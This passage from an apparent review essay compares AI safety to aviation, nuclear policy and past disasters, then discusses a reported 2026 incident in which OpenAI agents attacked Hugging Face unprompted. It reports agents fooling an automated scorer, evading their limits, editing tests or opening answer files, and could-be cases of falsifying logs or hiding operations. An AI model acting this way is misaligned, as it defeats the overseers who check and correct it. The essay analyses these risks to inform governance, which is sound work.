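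According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern airliner has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that missed a hazard, as on the 737 MAX. With AI, this verification is very difficult because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. Finding the hazards is harder too, since the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it. Developers therefore rely on methods such as red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods provide very little confidence.

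AI developers can more easily borrow aviation's practice of surrounding a doubtful part with better-understood ones. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple, thoroughly checked programs that keep a system within safe limits. For example, a guard can block any payment above $1,000 that an AI agent tries to make, whatever the reason for it. Guards work when checking an action is easier than choosing it, so they would be much less useful for judging whether a business plan is harmful.

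They also prefer arguments based on design to arguments based on probability. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the necessary material. That argument is more convincing than an estimate that an explosion is unlikely. By the same reasoning, running hacking tests on computers with no outside connection is better than trusting the AI agents to stay inside the test environment.

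Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to consider how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. These questions can help developers decide when to rely on iteration. A company can experiment with a chatbot's tone because it can restore the old version, but it should demand much stronger evidence before publishing a powerful model's weights, which it cannot take back.

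### Borrowing from nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies have peaceful and military uses and could cause global harm. They also recognise large differences: AI is software, private companies develop most of it, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

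The comparison works best for safety rules within one country. Several of the works recommend a single expert regulator, systems for learning from incidents, and rules that require developers to show that a risk is below an agreed limit before they go ahead. None of these measures depends on AI being physically similar to uranium.

The nuclear comparison works less well for controlling who has the technology. Inspectors can track nuclear material, and some researchers hope to track advanced computer chips the same way, since few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. A trained model's weights can also spread by copying, and Hatz notes that they have no direct nuclear equivalent.

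Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it doesn't hold, because people can also learn from failed policies. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would probably learn their secrets and be close behind. This is a serious problem for any plan to iterate quickly now and slow down at the end. But almost any comparison could be useful by Hatz's standard, so the review does not establish that nuclear rules would work for AI. The nuclear age also happened only once, and nobody can know how other policies would have turned out.

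### Borrowing from past disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think researchers exaggerate how different AI is from earlier technology. They identify six patterns behind past disasters that they also see in the AI industry: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators or users.

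Their example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. An internal test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and its risk department changed the test's assumptions in response. About two and a half years later, rising rates led to the bank's collapse. An AI company could make the same mistake by changing a safety test after a model fails it.

Kroll and colleagues cite the way large online services manage breakdowns as evidence that software companies can overcome such pressures. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it is down for longer, new features have to wait. The rule works because managers accept it before they know which launch it will delay, and because it is deliberately hard to override.

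AI developers could use the same method for errors that customers can survive, but they cannot set a budget for unrecoverable events, because even one would be too many. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding certain losses altogether is a different goal from keeping failures to an acceptable level. However, they reject talk of risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future systems, because they think it distracts from the harm that existing systems do. So their paper offers little help in judging whether iteration will still work on much more capable models.

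Several of the six patterns fit how OpenAI handled the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. But unlike the rubber O-rings on a space shuttle, the agents also looked for ways around their limits.

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, takes up that difference. The essay, named after a book by Nancy Leveson, shares her view of safety as a control problem but points out that an AI can "act back" on the people who are supposed to control it. The AI might falsify a developer's logs or influence lawmakers, and if AI takes over much of the research, fewer employees will be able to report wrongdoing. Engineers then need methods from computer security, which assume an opponent, as well as methods for preventing accidents.

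### Whether 2026 was a warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning and wrote that it might be the last. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent cheating by editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra's personal impression was that the coordinated attack in July was more than halfway from those cases to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

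Cotra thought there might not be another clear warning, because the July agents tried to fool an automated scorer and hardly tried to hide from people. Agents that tried to fool human investigators could leave much less evidence, and a company might also play down what it found. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. She did not predict a takeover in that time, though some readers thought she did. Others thought the July agents were only trying very hard to complete their tasks.

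Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* that there might not be another warning before things get quite bad. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* calls the attack about as clear a warning as anyone could have hoped for at this stage.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that the 2026 incidents were not particularly new, and that people had ignored nearly all the earlier warnings. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. This is good evidence that a warning can be front-page news and still change little. But people directed those operations, while nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the July incident did reveal a different danger.

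Early reactions to the attack seemed to support the pessimists. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people willing to acknowledge what the attack implied. When reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether it had come up in his meetings with members of Congress, he answered "not really", according to a post quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the attack raised international concern but still has not had the attention it deserves. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is more hopeful that the attack might be the jolt that politicians and the public need.

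The attack prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work and federal agencies to publish guidance, but the pauses were voluntary and the companies don't have to follow the guidance.

Cotra's prediction will be hard to check. If no incident on this scale comes to light in the next few years, the repairs may have worked, or the agents may have become better at hiding. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how thoroughly someone had searched and whether that search could have found agents that were trying to hide.
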